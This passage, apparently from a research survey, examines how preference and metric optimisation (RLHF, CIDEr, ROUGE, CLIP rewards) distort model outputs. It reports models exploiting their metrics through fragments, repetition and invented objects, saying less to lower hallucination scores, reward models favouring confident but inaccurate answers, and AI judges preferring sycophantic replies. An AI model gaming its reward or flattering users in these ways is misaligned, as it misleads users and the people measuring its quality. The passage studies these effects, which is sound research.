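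Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. They then had a language model describe each feature and used a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

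On LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points, and so did expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. In PRISM, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, and declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore combines ratings in which caution affects the win rate differently. The study provides little evidence about accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers.

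### Reading a reward model's criteria

Those studies describe the ratings, but a policy in training receives the reward model's score. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published ARGO, a method for turning a reward model into a readable rubric (a list of criteria for grading). Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, look for the rubric that makes a judge's preferences match the reward model's as closely as possible:

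$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for rubrics that reproduce the reward model's preferences. The first model also gets feedback on its earlier attempts.

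Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In one of the best rubrics for the user-trained model, relevance came first and usable content, such as code, lists or steps, came second, described as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy came fourth of eight. The rubric also included a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise, and a possible penalty for refusing to guess. In the rubric for the expert-trained model, accuracy came second, and invented details counted against an answer.

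These rubrics suggest, as Sodhi and colleagues warn, that optimizing for the ordinary users' approval could produce confident answers with hidden mistakes, but the researchers did not train a policy to test this. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, so the differences between their rubrics don't reflect taste alone. The fit is also loose. For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76 percent accuracy on new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' own choices reached only about 64 percent, probably because a reward model smooths out some of the noise in individual votes.

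ARGO also found that another reward model, which OpenAI had trained on people's judgments of how web pages look, preferred the page with the better layout even though some of that page's buttons didn't work. A rater can see the layout immediately but has to click a button to discover that it is broken, much as they have to check a claim to find a factual error.

### Experts and AI judges

Hiring experts as raters doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked reports that AI systems had written on scientific questions. Reading and ranking three reports took about 45 minutes or more. Across 600 pairs of reports, two experts agreed on the better one (or on a tie) 55 percent of the time. Giving half credit when just one of them declared a tie raises this to 83 percent.

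The experts' overall preferences hardly followed the reports' completeness. In two smaller rounds, of 60 and 75 comparisons, an automatic completeness score had a rank correlation of 0.00 and 0.09 with overall preference, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores for citation quality correlated more strongly, at 0.22 to 0.38. When the experts rated completeness by itself, its correlation with the automatic score was 0.49 and 0.21, so the score did measure something that experts recognized. The experts also had different priorities. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another's put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims.

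AI judges can depart from their own criteria too. To check for this, researchers can ask a judge to score each criterion as well as give an overall verdict, then measure how much of the variation in the verdicts the separate scores explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which the scores explained 74 percent of the variation for GPT-4o-mini and only 10 percent for a small DeepSeek model, even when the formula allowed for interactions between criteria. The remaining variation is noise or comes from something outside the rubric.

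AI judges also don't necessarily share people's tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they favored sycophantic answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may therefore change which qualities count without the developer deciding to change them.

### Are the ratings stable preferences?

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't, especially on questions of value. People will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

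Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. These counts cover only pairs chosen for their large gaps, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side, so the same answer could reasonably score lower next to better ones.

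People's general wishes look steadier than their individual ratings. After about 22 months, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of the participants their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. Of these, 92 percent agreed that the description still represented their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a pattern in raters' inconsistency, so collecting more ratings may not average it out. They used a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One rater scored two versions of a request to defeat a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because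 someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern is real, inconsistent ratings make a reward model more permissive as well as noisier. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better reward model.

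## What did image captioning models lose?

Researchers trained image captioning models directly on CIDEr, a formula that measures similarity to human captions. Scores rose on all the standard metrics, but a separate count later showed that several of the improved models more often named objects that weren't in the picture. The quirks of human raters can't explain this, because the overall rating used to train captioning models was usually a formula.

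### Training on CIDEr

The usual method is self-critical training, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. A captioning model first learns to imitate human captions. Then it writes two captions for each training image. For the sample $w^s$, it draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. For the greedy caption $\hat w$, it takes the most probable word at every step. The reward is the difference between their CIDEr scores:

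$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

Here $L$ is the loss that training minimizes, $r$ is the CIDEr score and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a caption. If the greedy caption scores 0.9, the update makes a sample that scores 1.1 more likely and a sample that scores 0.7 less likely. Subtracting the greedy score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, because that score doesn't depend on which sample the model drew. The formula includes no KL penalty and no comparison of the caption with the image.

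Training on CIDEr raised the simplest model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 (researchers usually multiply these scores by 100). BLEU-4 also rose from 28.6 to 31.9, ROUGE-L from 52.3 to 54.3 and METEOR from 24.1 to 25.5. Training on METEOR instead raised METEOR to 25.9 but lowered the other three, with CIDEr falling to 80.5. CIDEr therefore looked like a safe target, and Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it. But all four metrics compare a caption with the same human captions, so they can all miss the same error.

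During development, sentence fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for much of the early gain, even though Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D, the CIDEr variant with extra rules against gaming. They fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which lowered the scores of unfinished captions.

Training also made the models more confident, even when they were wrong. One test photo shows a red car standing in water near a city. Before self-critical training, the simplest models' first choice of caption was "a person on a boat in the water", with an average probability of about 43 percent per word. Afterwards it was "a man riding a boat in the water", at about 88 percent. This is only one image. None of the four metrics would reflect the change in confidence.

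### Counting invented objects

To measure errors that these metrics miss, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of objects in the image. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

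The list covers 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the image or a human caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave many visible objects out of their captions, while annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables. CHAIR ignores wrong colors and actions and doesn't penalize a caption for leaving things out.

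The table shows five captioning models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr.

| Model | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
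| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, while inventions clearly increased for three. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and the largest increase in inventions, or about 260 more false captions among the 5,000 test images. The three models that got worse all use attention, a mechanism for focusing on parts of the image, and had started with fewer inventions than the other two. With only five models, these patterns may be a coincidence.

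The result for Att2In also depends on how the model chooses its words. The captions in the table were generated with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. With greedy decoding, 10.8 percent of the trained model's captions contained an invention, the same as for the untrained model with beam search.

Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough, since a caption with enough correct words can still score well. In their example, a photo of a woman on the phone, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" gets a CIDEr score of 0.87, although there is no bench. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" gets 0.54. If a model in self-critical training had produced the true caption by greedy decoding and the false one by sampling, the difference in reward would be +0.33, and the update would make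 the false caption more likely. Neural Baby Talk, the model that wrote the false caption, had only learned by imitation, so the example illustrates the incentive and not the result of self-critical training.

Invented objects seem to lower people's ratings of a caption somewhat more than they lower its CIDEr score. When workers rated captions for 500 images, the correlation between CIDEr and their ratings was 0.28. Adding a term to the score that rewards captions without invented objects raised the correlation to 0.32.

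A model trained adversarially showed the opposite pattern. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish the model's captions from human ones, and the model earns a reward when that network fails. CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of captions with an invented object also fell, from 10.7 to 8.2 percent. Anyone choosing models by CIDEr would have rejected this one, although people in an earlier study had judged its captions to be about as good as the baseline's.

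Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, found the same pattern in their own training runs, though less clearly. For UpDown, which Rohrbach and colleagues call TopDown-BB, CIDEr rose from 108.4 to 121.5 and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.1 to 11.9 percent. For AoA, a newer model, that share rose only from 9.1 to 9.6 percent, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell slightly, from 6.2 to 6.1 percent.

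Biten and colleagues also gave the models a list of object names as an input, which came from an automatic object detector at test time. With this list, CIDEr training raised UpDown's CIDEr score from 112.7 to 124.7 while false captions fell from 6.4 to 5.9 percent. The resulting model had a higher score and fewer false captions than UpDown without the list, so a model can reach a high CIDEr score without producing more false captions. But AoA's false captions rose from 7.1 to 7.8 percent during CIDEr training even with the list.

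Rewarding completeness doesn't by itself stop a model from inventing things. Models trained only on a score like CIDEr often wrote generic descriptions or made things up. In *Convolutional Auto-encoding of Sentence Topics for Image Paragraph Generation*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2019) therefore added a reward for the share of common objects in the human description that the model's description also mentions. This encourages fuller descriptions, but an invented object doesn't lower that share.

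### Rewards that ignore grammar

CIDEr at least favors phrases that people use, which helps keep captions grammatical. SPICE, another caption metric, compares only content. It converts a caption into a graph of objects, their attributes and their relations, and compares that graph with one built from human captions.

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a model on SPICE alone. Given a photo of a fire truck, the model described a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit. When they trained on SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight, a combination they called SPIDEr, the caption became "a red fire truck is on a city street".

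Raters judged captions for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent. The share rated okay or better was 4 percentage points higher for a model trained on SPIDEr than for one trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, even though the second model scored higher on all of those metrics. Both models did better than the supervised baseline, which had 38 percent of its captions rated okay or better. For human captions, on a different set of images, the share was 87 percent.

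These ratings are little help in judging grammar, because the four grades are defined in terms of missing, wrong and invented content. Liu and colleagues also report no ratings for the model trained on SPICE alone. The evidence that SPICE damaged that model's grammar comes from a few sample captions, in which the damage is obvious.

The ratings also seem to conflict with the increase in invented objects that Rohrbach and colleagues found later. A caption with an obviously invented object counted as bad, yet training on metrics reduced the number of bad captions. The choice of model may explain this. Liu and colleagues used one that, much like FC, receives the image only once, before the first word. Invented objects also decreased in FC's captions.

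In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) left human captions out of the reward. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and texts from the web, to measure how well a caption matches its image. To test how specific the captions were, they used each one as a search query and checked whether the right image came first. They also measured how many of the annotators' words for the background and objects appeared in the caption.

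| Reward | CIDEr | Right image came first | Background words covered | Object words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8% | 25.5% |

The search engine found the right image more often from captions written by the model trained with the CLIP reward than from human captions (29.5 percent), although the engine was itself a CLIP model and may have favored the model's captions. But those captions could end in strings such as "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CIDEr collapsed because the captions contained both broken sentences and correct details that the human captions don't mention, and the metric can't separate these two causes.

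To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They trained an addition to CLIP to recognize the damaged captions, then included its grammar score in the reward. The model's captions kept most of their detail, and the stray words disappeared from the published examples.

Ten annotators then compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the model with the grammar reward 51 percent of the time and the CIDEr-trained model 31 percent of the time, and they called the rest ties. The five questions covered overall quality, background, objects, attributes and relations, but not grammar. The annotators didn't rate captions from the model trained on CLIP alone, so their judgments don't show how much its broken sentences would have bothered readers.

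### Fewer inventions, less description

Today's vision-language models can write whole paragraphs about an image, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that hallucination was about ten times as common in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones. InstructBLIP is a 2023 model, and many researchers now train models specifically to avoid hallucination. As with text summaries, this training can lead models to leave out details, because a model can make fewer mistakes by describing less.

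Suppose a photo shows eight objects, and a model's description names four of them plus one that isn't there. Its invention rate is 20 percent, and it covers half of the real objects. If the model names only the two most obvious objects, the invention rate falls to zero, but coverage falls to two out of eight. Some readers may prefer the shorter description. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people with impaired vision differed on whether correctness or coverage mattered more to them.

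Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, studied this shortcut in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. They used a larger model to mark 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 photos, then refined its instructions until they found no errors in a fresh sample of 30 images per kind. With these labels, a program could check Qwen's descriptions during training.

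The model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and with two variants of it. A separate test used a language model to split each description into individual facts. The original model's detailed descriptions contained 41.6 facts on average, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after a variant called DAPO. The descriptions also became more faithful to the images, so someone tracking only faithfulness would have missed the loss of detail.

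GRPO contributes to the problem by giving a whole description one score. If nine details are right and one is invented, a low score makes the nine correct details less likely too. When Long and colleagues penalized only the invention rate of whole descriptions, that rate fell to 4 percent, but coverage also fell sharply. When they instead rewarded a combined score for accuracy and coverage, coverage rose, but the invention rate rose to 17 percent.

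Their solution, SCAPO, scores each part of a sentence separately:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it names any absent object}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it names none of the listed objects}\\ +1 & \text{if it names a real object for the first time}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats real objects}\end{cases}$$

The first condition takes priority, so a correct detail can't compensate for an invention in the same part of the sentence. Across the 160 kinds of object, the invention rate fell from 11.8 to 9.4 percent and coverage rose from 50.5 to 69.6 percent. The number of facts per description stayed about the same as the original model's. In this case, saying less was therefore a loss that a different way of giving rewards could avoid.

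Coverage improved mainly for objects that counted toward the reward. Long and colleagues also trained SCAPO with COCO's labels, which include only 80 kinds of object. Coverage of those objects rose from 64.3 to 78.8 percent, but coverage of the larger set rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. Measuring completeness on only those 80 kinds would therefore have hidden how little coverage improved on the larger set.

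### How much of the improvement is silence?

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the published progress could come from mentioning less. The study covers four models that other researchers had trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, to hallucinate less. Lee made the original model stop writing sooner by raising the score of the end-of-text marker until it covered no more real objects than the trained model did. If its invention rate had then fallen as far as the trained model's, stopping sooner would have been as effective as the training.

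| Model | Invented share of object mentions | Real objects covered | Words per caption | Improvement reproduced by stopping sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | Too uncertain to say |

On a second set of 500 images, stopping sooner reproduced 58, 61 and 74 percent of the improvement for the first three trained models, so some of their progress was real. RLAIF-V kept the most. On another benchmark, AMBER, where RLAIF-V had lost only 1.8 points of coverage, stopping sooner reproduced 20 percent of its improvement.

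When Lee made the trained models write more, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2 to 9 percent of their lost object coverage, and 94 to 96 percent of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's caption for the same image named about half of the kinds of object that these models missed.

Lee then added back objects that only the original model had named, if it had been confident about them. Coverage returned to within one point of the original's, but 55 to 59 percent of the added objects were false, which erased most of the improvement in invention rates. With each kind of object counted once per caption, the rates were 21.6 percent for RLAIF-V, 25.0 for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8 for CSR, compared with 26.9 for the original model. This looks more like a real trade-off than what Long and colleagues found, but Lee only edited finished captions.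 Training that rewards coverage from the start might do better.

How much a model's score improves when it writes shorter captions depends on the measure. The share of captions with any invented object is especially easy to lower this way, because each additional object mentioned is another chance for error. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an example with VTI, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it generates text. VTI lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 53 to 36 percent and shortened captions by 18 percent, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented did not improve.

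Researchers often report caption length as a check for lost content. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, report that their method cut captions from 61 words to 30 and coverage from 78 to 70 percent. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports that the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with hallucinations fell from 46.3 to 5.1 percent, while outputs stayed about as long as before. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) also reports fewer hallucinations without shorter outputs. But length alone can't rule out a loss of content. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's, yet they covered 12 percentage points fewer of the real objects.

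The training examples can also determine how much a model leaves out. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) compared three ways of building pairs of better and worse descriptions to train the same model. One shortened captions by more than 70 percent. In a published example, its caption contained no hallucinations but left out much of the scene. The captions from the other two methods also avoided the original caption's hallucinations and stayed closer to its length.

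## What did summarization models lose, and what did they gain?

Researchers have trained summarization models on a formula, as with captions, and on people's choices. Models trained on the formula ROUGE scored higher on it but produced broken sentences. OpenAI's labelers rated summaries from models trained on people's choices higher in every respect, but later automatic checks found that similar models had become less accurate.

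### Higher ROUGE, worse sentences

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied self-critical training to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reward was ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest shared sequence of words. They also trained a model on a mixture of this reward and ordinary imitation:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{rl}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{ml}}$$

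Minimizing $L_{\text{rl}}$ raises the expected ROUGE score, while minimizing $L_{\text{ml}}$ makes the words of the reference summary more probable. The parameter γ sets the balance between the two. For 100 articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
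|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (supervised baseline) | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race in Bahrain, starts with two good sentences and ends with "In 11 races", "The race", "To lead 2,000 laps" and the stray words "In" and "And". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised baseline's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. Common words probably raise the score because they match something in most references, just as "with a" and "and a" raised the early CIDEr scores of captioning models. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran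 to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Little of this loss was a real trade-off, since the mixed model beat the supervised baseline on all four measures. Only the last two points or so of ROUGE-L might have required worse writing. Even that is doubtful on a second dataset, from the New York Times, where the mixed model came within 0.2 points of the ROUGE-only model on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. However, nobody rated the readability of those summaries.

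Nobody rated accuracy on either dataset. All three models made mistakes when summarizing the Button article. The mixed model, which had the best ratings, described Button as a teammate in the 11 races, where the article referred to Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg.

A model trained on ROUGE can even get credit for reproducing mistakes in the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their labelers often preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to its reference summary. They examined 20 of 143 cases in which the three sentences scored at least three points higher on the seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

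Later work used reinforcement learning without damaging readability. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences for rewriting. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of an earlier supervised model on both relevance and readability. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used a reward that gave extra weight to important words and also checked whether the summary followed logically from the reference. People preferred these summaries to the same supervised model's on both measures.

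### Gains on all four scales

On Reddit posts, the RLHF models that Stiennon and colleagues trained had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised baselines, but labelers rated their summaries higher for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect 7 for overall quality on 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 20 percent for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23 percent for the human-written references.

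The ratings for one post show how coverage and accuracy can rise together. In the post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so that boss gave her no shifts for the week. She asks how to make up for it.

| Summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Title of the post | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
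| Supervised baseline (6.7B) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| RLHF model (6.7B) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

In the supervised baseline's summary, she "has been scheduled for the wrong week", which is false and omits what happened. The RLHF model's summary described the situation correctly, so it gained on both accuracy and coverage. If summaries of the same post often differ in this way, accuracy and coverage covary positively, and rewarding one raises the other.

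Coverage seems to have driven the overall ratings. The paper includes labelers' scores for 21 summaries of three Reddit posts, and in all of them the overall score is within one point of the coverage score. Accuracy hardly varied, with 19 of the 21 getting a 7, so these examples can't show how much labelers would have minded errors. One human-written summary with a 7 for coverage got a 6 overall despite a 4 for accuracy, which by the instructions means it had at least one substantial false or unsupported statement.

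The accuracy scores may also be a little generous. In another post, a woman complains that her boyfriend plays a video game for at least two hours a day, and all day at weekends if he can. The smaller RLHF model wrote that he plays "all day", without limiting this to weekends. Its summary still got a 7 for accuracy, although the labelers' rules allowed at most a 5.

The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from copying. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a forerunner of this project, labelers preferred sentences copied from the source, and the summarizer learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur in the post in the same order. For the 6.7B models, this share fell from 48.9 percent before RLHF to 46.0 percent after.

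### Longer summaries

Part of the improvement came from length. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted which summary a labeler would choose, based on which models wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of their length ratio. They then set the logarithm to zero to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. Length explained about a third of the 6.7B RLHF model's lead over its supervised baseline. The correction lowered the share of the RLHF model's summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones from about 70 to 65 percent.

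This correction applies only to overall preference, not to the separate scales. Length probably explains more of the gain in coverage, because a longer summary can include more of the post.

The same models also summarized news articles without training on news. The 6.7B RLHF model scored 5.25 overall and the supervised baseline scored 4.41, but the RLHF model's summaries were also longer, averaging 175 characters to the baseline's 127. Within each model's summaries, an additional 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 points higher for the RLHF model and 0.38 points higher for the baseline. At those rates, the extra 48 characters account for between 0.18 and 0.42 of the 0.84-point difference.

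Conciseness is the quality that RLHF is most likely to have lowered here. The labelers' instructions for choosing between summaries mentioned it, but the four rating scales did not include it, so the ratings could not show a decline. The reward model undervalued it. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to existing summaries, then had other people and the reward model compare the versions. When the improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2 and 66.0 percent.) When the improvement made a summary longer, people and the reward model preferred the new version about equally often, at 88.6 and 89.2 percent.

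The reward model was much better at detecting some kinds of inaccuracy. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. Such gross errors therefore lowered the policy's reward, which may be why accuracy rose along with coverage.

These results hold only for moderate optimization. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality first rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of people's preferences. The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7B model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wonders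 if it's too late to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in that style.

The topic is still recognizable, but the grammar is broken and the post mentions no logistics. Labelers compared these summaries only as wholes, so their choices don't show whether accuracy began to fall before overall quality did. A developer would need to know this to decide when to stop.

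*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced part of the original result, reporting that larger models again won more often against the human-written summaries. This result is evidence about overall quality, so it does not independently check the separate gains.

### Lower scores for factual consistency

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) found the opposite for accuracy, which they measured with two automatic metrics, AlignScore and FactCC. Both metrics use a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

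AlignScore splits the summary into $n$ pieces $s_i$ and the source into pieces $d_j$. For each piece of the summary, it finds the piece of the source that supports it best, and then averages these values, with $a$ as the degree of support:

$$\text{AlignScore}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,a(s_i,d_j)$$

FactCC is cruder because it gives the source and the summary to a single classifier, which predicts whether the source supports the summary as a whole. Neither metric measures coverage, so a summary that only repeats one sentence from the source should score very well on both.

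The table shows scores on Reddit posts before and after training on human preferences. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4B parameters) | 84.9 → 73.1 | 43.2 → 41.5 | 25.8 → 22.6 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 89.6 → 81.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 | 26.8 → 23.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 91.4 → 90.2 | 73.7 → 64.1 | 15.6 → 18.3 |

AlignScore fell for all three models, by 11.8, 8.1 and 1.2 points. On FactCC, GPT-J's score rose slightly and LLaMA's fell the most, even though LLaMA had lost almost nothing on AlignScore. Meta had already used RLHF on the LLaMA model before releasing it, so its first score is not a supervised baseline in the usual sense.

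Ye and colleagues found a lower accuracy score after preference training. They did not compare the overall quality of the RLHF summaries with that of the supervised ones, so their results don't show whether a higher overall rating hid the loss.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation that is easy to check is decoding, the way a model chooses its words. Stiennon and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Ye and colleagues used beam search. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-J with both in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. Their RLHF model was the public one Ye and colleagues used. They also trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

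| GPT-J trained by | AlignScore, beam | AlignScore, greedy | FactCC, beam | FactCC, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.2 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 53.5 |
| RLHF | 83.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 47.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 88.1 | 82.6 | 61.7 | 54.1 |

After RLHF, AlignScore was 6.1 points lower with beam search and 7.7 points lower with greedy decoding, so decoding doesn't explain the disagreement. But switching the supervised model from beam search to greedy decoding lowered AlignScore by 5.7 points, almost as much as RLHF did. A comparison that used a different decoding method for each model could therefore easily hide an effect of training or show one that doesn't exist.

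The table also casts doubt on the rise in FactCC that Ye and colleagues found for GPT-J. Choi and colleagues measured a fall of almost 10 points under beam search, and their FactCC scores are much higher throughout. The two groups' AlignScore results differ by less than two points for both the supervised and the RLHF model. AlignScore is therefore the better guide here, and both groups found that it fell.

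A second possible explanation is that the people who supplied the preferences didn't care enough about accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest this, citing the finding by Hosking and colleagues that overall ratings give factual errors little weight. But the public GPT-J model learned from the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and OpenAI's labelers judged the company's own models more accurate after training on the same source of data. DPO on these comparisons lowered GPT-J's AlignScore by only about one point, so the preferences alone can't explain a loss of six to eight points.

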